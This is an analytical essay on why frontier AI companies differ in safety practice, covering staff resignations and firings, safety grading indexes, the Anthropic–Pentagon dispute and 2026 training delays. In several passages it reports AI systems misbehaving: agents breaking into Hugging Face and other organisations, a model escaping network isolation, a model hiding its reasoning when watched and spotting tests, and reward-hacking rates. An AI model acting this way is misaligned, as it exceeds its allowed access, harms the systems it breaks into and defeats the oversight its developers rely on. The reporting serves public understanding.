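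When employees justify safety work by its business benefits, the company's goals determine which problems get attention. Several studies describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners worried that arguments from profit led to superficial compliance. For frontier developers, this strategy shares a weakness with relying on customer demand, because buyers have little reason to ask for tests that protect other people. Someone who has spent years justifying safety work by its benefits to the product may find it hard to argue for a precaution that doesn't improve the product.

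This research describes obstacles better than it measures what staff achieve. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the findings may not apply to Chinese developers. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, and all of them had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Most of the literature also concerns fairness and transparency, where a mistake rarely threatens the whole company.

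### Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within days and spread its work across other groups. On 28 May, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic.

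On the same day, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee of its board. The timing suggests that the company was responding to the criticism, but it didn't say so. In the same announcement, it said it had begun training its next frontier model, and a company might set up such a committee at that point anyway. The committee at first included Altman, and it later gained the right to halt a release. If Leike's resignation helped to create the committee, his departure had a larger effect than anyone could see that summer, but OpenAI also lost a dedicated team, and a rival gained that team's leader.

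The evidence is much clearer for another dispute that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had left in April and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares. Vox then published details of the agreements that departing employees had to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. The documents and the company's response link the change to the protest. The change was also easy for OpenAI to make, since it didn't delay any model.

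### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

In July 2026, employees of several major developers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. The signatories included Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

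The heads of two of the companies that would have to slow down have since endorsed the idea. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and that Altman said he agreed. Amodei's wording is some evidence that the letter influenced him, or at least how he presented his position. The timing is weaker evidence, because many other things happened between July and September.

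But the signatories asked for something their leaders had already said they might want. In June, Anthropic had written that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development, and Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had supported an eventual global body that could help do so, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. In the race model, too, every team would gain from an agreement that bound all of them. An executive can therefore endorse a coordinated slowdown without giving anything up until rivals join. A letter asking one company to stop alone would have been a harder test of employees' influence, and far fewer of them might have signed it.

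### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

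Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about the company's situation because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is essentially the market account of safety practices, from someone who had worked at both companies. His resignation is good evidence that he believed it, and he had little financial reason to say so, but four months is a short time to judge how Anthropic behaves under pressure.

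Four days later, Amodei published an essay promising that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI and postponed its share offering until 2027, citing safety. Coxon had called for agreements between laboratories to slow down, or a temporary ban on some advances, so the executives moved toward his position. WYSO connects the two events through the public attention his posts attracted, but doesn't quote either executive crediting him.

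There were several other possible causes. In late August, outside investigators had published their findings about the Hugging Face breach, which Coxon described as a shock. On the Thursday of that week, a US senator said he was investigating OpenAI, and more than 15 states had already opened investigations. The next day, researchers linked OpenAI's agents to another attack. Coxon thought the breach had made agreements between companies more viable, so he might agree that it helped his protest succeed. Sceptics also suspected that the companies had financial reasons to delay going public. Amodei may well have been working on his essay before Coxon resigned.

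Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned earlier, in February 2026, with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He also suggested that it was hard to ensure the organisation's values guided its actions, Scripps News reported. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Sharma had a more senior safety role than Coxon, but he left before the breach, when fewer people were paying attention. This suggests that what a resignation could achieve depended a lot on the public mood.

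The best-documented effect of Coxon's resignation was on his colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Drake Thomas, another safety employee, wrote that he would give up his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Wang, at OpenAI, responded that it was "hard to overstate" the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Some of them replied to Coxon directly, so timing is not the only evidence that his resignation prompted them to speak. His leaving made it easier for others to speak up from inside, which is the opposite of what Hirschman saw on the railway.

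### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently criticised the industry or the company in public. On 11 September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

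OpenAI said it dismissed the three because an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The investigation followed an article in The Information on 1 September about a new technique in the Astra model that reportedly made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal.

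The three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information. Korbak said he was told he had talked to a third party through unapproved channels, but OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR on its investigation of the breach, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang said she was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI later said the access itself wasn't the problem and that unapproved use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings.

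Before this, the three had been trying to protect one of the few ways to check what advanced models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's investigators used this written reasoning to work out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face. In August, Balesni and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide the reasoning, and Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had argued for giving METR more access to the company's records.

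The timing fits both explanations, that OpenAI was protecting secrets and that it was punishing critics. It began the investigation soon after an apparent leak, as a company concerned only with secrecy would, but it also dismissed three critics within a month of their public posts. Wiblin thought the different reasons given to each researcher looked like pretexts, although he acknowledged later reporting that traced the firings to a leak investigation. Both explanations could be partly true if executives judged the same breach more harshly when a critic committed it. Security staff also questioned other employees, so the most useful evidence would be whether any of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. OpenAI hasn't published its findings.

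ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access. But Altman had already promised in September to admit evaluators, so the letter may have made the promise more embarrassing to break but not changed the company's plans.

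The dismissals may have had more effect on other employees. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". That would make auditors' access less useful, since they rely on employees to tell them where to look. The researchers have an interest in this interpretation, but OpenAI could test it by publishing clear rules for contact with auditors, which Korbak has asked for, and by letting the auditors survey staff anonymously.

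### Years of warnings about security

Employees' warnings can also go unanswered for a long time and still matter later. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published by The Indian Express, cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. The critics took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

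In August 2026, according to one of the newspaper's sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. The breach in July probably explains why this happened then, nearly four years after the first warnings. The warnings may still have influenced what OpenAI did, because managers have to decide quickly what to fix after an incident, and employees who have already described the weaknesses can save them months.

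### Staying inside or refusing to lend credibility

The usual argument for staying is that someone has to do the work. The classifiers that protect Claude against misuse exist because capable people stayed to build them, and if they had resigned, the company might have hired others who cared less. Staff also learn things that outsiders can't, and may be present while a decision can still be changed.

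Critics answer that safety researchers can make a developer's dangerous decisions look responsible. Recruits, journalists and regulators can't inspect those decisions themselves, so they take the presence of respected researchers as a sign that the company can be trusted. The researchers' work may also make models easier to sell. If the company would build the same systems on the same schedule without them, they may be improving its reputation more than safety.

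Hirschman described a similar trap among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. The administration gave them a recognised role as dissenters, which eased their consciences and made their objections predictable, so colleagues could listen politely and carry on. He also saw that members of an organisation doing serious harm can become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse. By that reasoning, no amount of deterioration would justify leaving. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, and by occasionally asking which decisions would have been different without them.

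Whether to stay or leave depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release or who runs a safeguard that works has a strong reason to stay. The argument for leaving to avoid lending the company credibility applies most to a well-known researcher who has little influence over decisions. It is weaker for an engineer whom the public doesn't know, because their presence doesn't reassure anyone.

Employees can also keep their jobs and publicly refuse to reassure anyone, as Hubinger did when he agreed with Coxon. He can keep working on the problem, and people who might have been reassured by his presence know what he thinks. But the employer has to tolerate this, and since October, OpenAI's staff have had more reason to doubt that theirs does.

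## Why do companies under similar pressure choose differently?

Researchers who give up on one AI developer often move to another, which would make little sense if all developers behaved alike. Independent graders have found large differences between companies that compete for the same customers, chips and staff. These differences are the main evidence that competition alone does not determine safety practices, so it matters what the graders measured.

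### What the graders found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who do this work. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A framework that says the company "may consider" a pause scores lower than one that promises to pause.

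The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including testing, governance and the harm that models already cause. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within a domain. The newest edition came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

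| | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Its grade for safety frameworks | Its grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D | F |

None of these companies scores well. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54% just by copying, for each criterion, the best provision any of the 12 had already adopted, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

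Google DeepMind and Meta score almost the same in one assessment but very differently in the other. Meta's framework describes concrete ways a catastrophe could happen, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also counts test results, research and how the models behave, and Google DeepMind does much better on these.

### Grading documents and grading conduct

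Both assessments are better at measuring what companies publish than what they do. Stelling and colleagues took every framework at face value, so a company with careful practices and a short policy could score below one that breaks its promises. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. They also checked whether a company had a given process, but couldn't check how good it was.

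The Future of Life Institute looked at more kinds of evidence, but it couldn't verify companies' claims and often couldn't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. For example, Meta's written policy on whistleblowers scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, yet both received a C- for current harms, well above Meta.

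Timing also affects what the grades cover. Stelling's team graded the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the commitment to pause. The index came after Anthropic had dropped that commitment. It recommended that the company reverse the change, but its reviewers still gave Anthropic the best grade for frameworks. OpenAI's C in the index doesn't reflect the year's best-known safety failure, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five weeks after the cut-off date.

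The graders also have their own interests. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third of the 12. Companies earn credit in the index for answering the institute's survey, which xAI didn't do this time, and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence.

A newer project tests models directly. In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan published results for "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's larger Gemini 4 models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

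These results don't depend on what companies say about themselves, and they broadly support ranking Anthropic and OpenAI highly. However, they measure how models behave rather than how companies make decisions. A company might train a well-behaved model because customers complain about cheating, yet still be reckless about pathogens. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, though Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings.

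### Rival explanations for the gap

Companies may choose differently because their customers differ. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want predictable models and can take a large contract elsewhere. Meta gives its AI away to users of its social networks, who have less power to demand anything. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table fairly well, but OpenAI has an enormous consumer business and still scores close to Anthropic.

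Google and Meta score below Anthropic and OpenAI on safety, even though they can fund AI from advertising and so should have more room for caution than companies that depend on investors' money. As with any organisational slack, managers still decide how to use that money.

Founder control alone doesn't explain a low score. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Musk controls xAI, the two lowest scorers, but Google's founders also hold most of its votes, and Anthropic's founders have since secured a majority of theirs.

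**Age.** xAI was founded only in 2023, so it has had less time to develop procedures. But Anthropic is six years younger than OpenAI and eleven years younger than DeepMind.

**Founders' beliefs.** The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Musk had been giving similar warnings for years, and he helped found OpenAI partly because he was worried about AI. Yet his own company came last of the five, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Founders' statements about the danger are therefore a poor guide to how much they will spend on safety.

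People's choices about where to work can widen a small early difference between two companies, because the newcomers go on to write the policies. For example, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Jan Leike later followed them. These choices also make it hard to separate the effect of a company's leaders from that of its staff, since the staff joined partly because of the leaders' reputation.

### Why five companies can't settle it

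Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in both assessments. Five companies form ten possible pairs, so a characteristic that two companies share by chance has a one in ten probability of belonging to this pair. Someone who tried a dozen unrelated characteristics would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one that matched perfectly by coincidence.

Several real characteristics fit the scores equally well. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, have an overseer whose duties go beyond profit, and originated with the same small group of people. The scores can't show which of these matters, because no company has one without the others. Statistical software wouldn't help, because an equation with four explanatory factors and a constant can reproduce any five scores exactly, even random ones.

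The companies aren't independent cases, because they hire one another's staff and, as their frameworks show, borrow one another's ideas. Including smaller developers such as Cohere or Naver adds data, but they differ from OpenAI in so many ways that the comparison becomes less informative.

Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F. Neither company had changed its controlling founder, so the founder's identity can't explain the new grades. But the institute had added two indicators, and xAI had stopped answering the survey, so part of the change may come from how the companies were graded.

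### Do individual managers make a measurable difference?

Management researchers have studied many more companies in other industries. Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper echelons theory in their 1984 paper *Upper Echelons*. They argued that an organisation partly reflects its top managers, because managers can notice only some of what is happening to a large company and interpret it in the light of their experience and values. Two executives who receive the same report may therefore see different problems in it.

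Researchers can rarely measure what executives perceive, so Hambrick and Mason suggested using observable facts about them instead, such as age, education and career. For instance, they expected younger managers to take more risks, and managers from sales or product research to emphasise growth more than those from accounting or production. They also thought that the characteristics of the whole top team would predict a company's conduct better than those of the chief executive alone.

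Applying this approach to AI developers would mean comparing their leaders' backgrounds. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were research scientists, while Sam Altman ran an investment programme for start-ups. But OpenAI scored between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a simple division between scientists and businesspeople doesn't fit the scores. Hassabis also answers to Google's chief executive, so it is unclear whose background should count.

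An executive's background may also predict a company's decision without causing it. If a company that wants to grow hires a chief executive from sales, its growth will follow her appointment whether or not she contributed to it. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tried to address this problem in *Managing with Style* (2003) by following managers from one company to another. Their data covered about 600 large American companies from 1969 to 1999, and just over 500 executives who had held a top post in at least two of them, for at least three years at each.

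Bertrand and Schoar first estimated what each company normally did, allowing for its size, its performance and the year. Then they asked whether the remaining differences followed particular executives from one company to another. Suppose a company buys more businesses under one chief executive than under others, and the next company she runs does too. Neither company's usual behavior can explain that, so Bertrand and Schoar would attribute it to her "style".

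Adding managers to the calculation raised the share of variation it could explain from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 78% to 83% for research and development spending, and from 72% to 77% for return on assets. Companies' lasting characteristics therefore explained far more of their research spending than managers did, while individual managers were relatively more important for acquisitions, which are large, occasional decisions. Stopping a training run is also a large, occasional decision, so it resembles an acquisition more than a yearly budget.

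The usual objection is that boards choose managers to suit a strategy. A board that has decided to cut costs will hire someone known for cutting costs, and the cuts will then look like her style. Bertrand and Schoar found that the changes generally didn't begin before the manager arrived, which suggests she wasn't just continuing an existing trend. But the board may already have decided on the change and been waiting for someone to carry it out.

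Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested the objection in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). They found no unusually large policy changes after chief executives left for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or illness, but large changes did follow when boards had forced the departure. These findings count heavily against the idea that companies' policies swing with whoever happens to be in charge. They count less against the idea that managers differ, because a board would have no reason to pick a particular person for a new strategy if anyone could carry it out equally well.

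Nobody can repeat either study on frontier AI, because no one has been chief executive of two of the five companies and none of the five has permanently replaced its leader since safety frameworks were first introduced. The nearest substitute is a case in which two of these leaders faced almost the same decision at the same time.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic and OpenAI chose differently under similar pressure in the last week of February 2026. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and had been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and insisted that September on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all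 but two of its restrictions.

Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life before the law was updated to prevent it. He thought that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence.

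A Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The department objected to a supplier deciding the matter. It gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to accept, and threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei refused on Thursday. On Friday, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

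In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI accepted the phrase Anthropic had rejected, "all lawful purposes", but said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against automated high-stakes decisions about people. After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, with the March wording |
|---|---|---|
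| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| **Autonomous weapons** | None until the technology is reliable and proper oversight exists | The AI can't direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control |
| **Means of enforcement** | Contract terms, and restrictions trained into Claude | Contract terms, OpenAI's own safeguards, cloud-only access, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

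The contract's wording on weapons is weaker because it depends on what law and policy require. OpenAI replies that the contract locks in the versions of those rules in force when it was signed, and that a model available only through the cloud can't power an autonomous weapon. The contract's wording on surveillance ended up close to what Anthropic had wanted. The March addition covers purchased data, which Amodei had used as an example, so his refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms.

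### What each company gained and lost

Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth about 4% of its revenue in 2025 and little more than 1% of the $16.8 billion that *AI #190* (thezvi) gives as its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The designation that followed in March was a much larger threat, because it required the Pentagon to remove Claude within 180 days and barred defence contractors from using it in their work for the department.

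Anthropic's estimates of the damage have varied with the audience. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei reassured customers in March that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Anthropic has since claimed that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it is suing the government and so has reason to choose a high figure. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that customers might demand extra protection in their contracts.

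Users who disliked OpenAI's deal pushed Anthropic's Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. The designation also didn't stop Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. OpenAI gained the government's goodwill and access to classified work, but had to defend the agreement in public and revise it within days.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally, partly because it used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic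 Ban* explains that the second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. It reports that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that any contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive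 since 2018. The press had reported no decision by early December, so the Pentagon's ban remains in force.

### Different convictions or different customers?

The simplest reading is that Amodei cared more about the two limits than Altman did. Anthropic refused even though it had something to lose and knew what the government was threatening. It had also held to the same limits during months of negotiations before the confrontation became public, when refusing brought it much less publicity. But this account of the negotiations comes from Anthropic's own court filing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described much wider restrictions in November, including bans on battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

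Commercial incentives explain the difference nearly as well. Anthropic asks businesses to trust that its models will behave as promised, and it recruits researchers who care about such limits. Giving way to a threat could have hurt it more with those groups than losing a contract worth 4% of revenue. xAI was in a very different position because Musk also runs the rocket company SpaceX, which holds about $8 billion in defence contracts, according to a complaint described in *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency*. That is 40 times the value of Anthropic's contract. Almost anyone running both xAI and SpaceX would think hard before refusing the Pentagon.

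This explanation fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI also depends on public trust and on researchers who could leave, and it had no classified contract to protect, though it could gain one by signing. The surge in Claude's popularity suggests OpenAI's leaders underestimated how much signing would hurt their standing with users. Different executives might have foreseen that or waited a week before signing.

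The two leaders may also have disagreed about facts more than values. OpenAI trusted existing law and its own technical controls to prevent the uses both companies opposed. Amodei thought the law had fallen behind. Someone very concerned about surveillance could accept OpenAI's contract if they believed its controls would work. OpenAI's staff may also be better placed to notice a violation than Anthropic's were. According to the Future of Life Institute, when a reporter asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an air strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He added that the use wouldn't have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

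The comparison is also weaker because the two companies may not have had the same offer. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach a similar deal. If Judge Lin is right that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, they might have refused it terms they gave OpenAI. Part of the difference would then come from the government's choice rather than the companies'.

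Even so, competition didn't determine the choice. Anthropic refused and went on to raise more money in a share listing than any company had before, while OpenAI signed and stayed at the frontier. A different chief executive of Anthropic could probably have accepted something like OpenAI's contract, if the Pentagon had offered it, and told staff that the red lines were intact. Amodei's judgement therefore probably mattered, but Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract and had customers who liked the refusal.

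## Why did companies hold back models in 2026?

Altman and Amodei gave the Pentagon different answers in February, but by the end of November both had interrupted or postponed training and were withholding models they could have sold. They still ran the same companies against the same main rivals, so their characters and customers alone can't explain why they became more cautious in the second half of the year.

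### From the July accidents to the November delay

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September, Google disclosed three break-ins from May after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU.

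In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tightened security around Astra. Other work on the model could continue if it met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra the following week. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, called the pause expensive and admirable, but pointed to the findings of researchers who tested Astra. About half the time, the model could tell that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, although the pause hadn't settled that question.

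Altman told Fortune on 12 September that OpenAI would postpone its share offering until 2027, citing safety, WYSO reported. The postponement didn't stop any training or hold back a model. Later that month OpenAI halted training for 11 days after a model in training got around its network isolation. On 28 September it called off the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI held back that version but not the whole line, since Gray Swan was publishing test results for a GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Outsiders have little evidence to check OpenAI's claim that the training halt hurt it competitively.

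Anthropic began holding models back before the accidents. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept Mythos from the public from February to June, and had probably given up much of its several-month lead by doing so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, cites that claim alongside Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, in which the company told investors it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

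Five weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced what is almost certainly the same delay. He said it would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and added a second purpose, improving the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

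Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept everything they already had. Anthropic had also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, although only vetted organisations could use Mythos. The company is keeping other new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. These transfers could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay, because a training run can start in January but the engineers may not return.

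### What Amodei says changed his mind

Amodei used to oppose such calls. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. He has since said that models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter, quotes him comparing the study of their dangers to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. In January 2026 he published a long essay about AI's risks. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (thezvi), read it as a commitment to keep racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

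By September Amodei had changed his mind. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) sets out the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the middle of the year, partly because it had begun to help build its successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second was the swarm of OpenAI agents. He estimated that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

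He proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. The second step would require the US government to waive antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae pointed out that letting outsiders watch the company's work doesn't slow it down.

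The second essay, published on 30 November, was mostly about legislation. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments before frontier training runs, disclosure of serious incidents, independent testing that could block a release, and evaluators inside each company. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule itself, with an exemption for safety research.

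On the same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay for OpenAI. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches noted that they gave no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### Five explanations for the same caution

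The breach at Hugging Face brought investigations, alarmed employees and gave executives new information, each of which could have made companies more careful. We would therefore expect companies to hold back more models after July under almost any explanation. To tell the explanations apart, we have to look for details that fit some but not others.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
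|---|---|
| Legal and reputational exposure | Companies hold back after the public learns of an accident, and the most exposed company holds back most |
| Expected regulation | Companies adopt measures that lawmakers are likely to require, and relax when new laws become less likely |
| Staff pressure | Companies do what employees have asked for, even without an accident |
| Leaders' changed beliefs | Companies accept costs before outsiders know of a danger, and go on accepting them once attention fades |
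| Advantage from rules that bind rivals | Companies publicise small sacrifices and ask for laws that would cost their rivals more |

OpenAI's legal and reputational exposure explains its conduct well. The state and Senate investigations had already begun when Altman postponed the offering. WYSO noted that AI developers had few legal duties to report such incidents and that California's reporting law has a high threshold. OpenAI therefore probably had more to fear from lawsuits and lost trust than from a penalty for not reporting.

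A share offering would have increased OpenAI's legal risk, because a company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks and may face claims if it misleads investors. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous article hostile to Amodei. OpenAI would have had to describe a much larger attack while the investigations continued. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but a chief executive who cared only about legal risk could have made the same decision.

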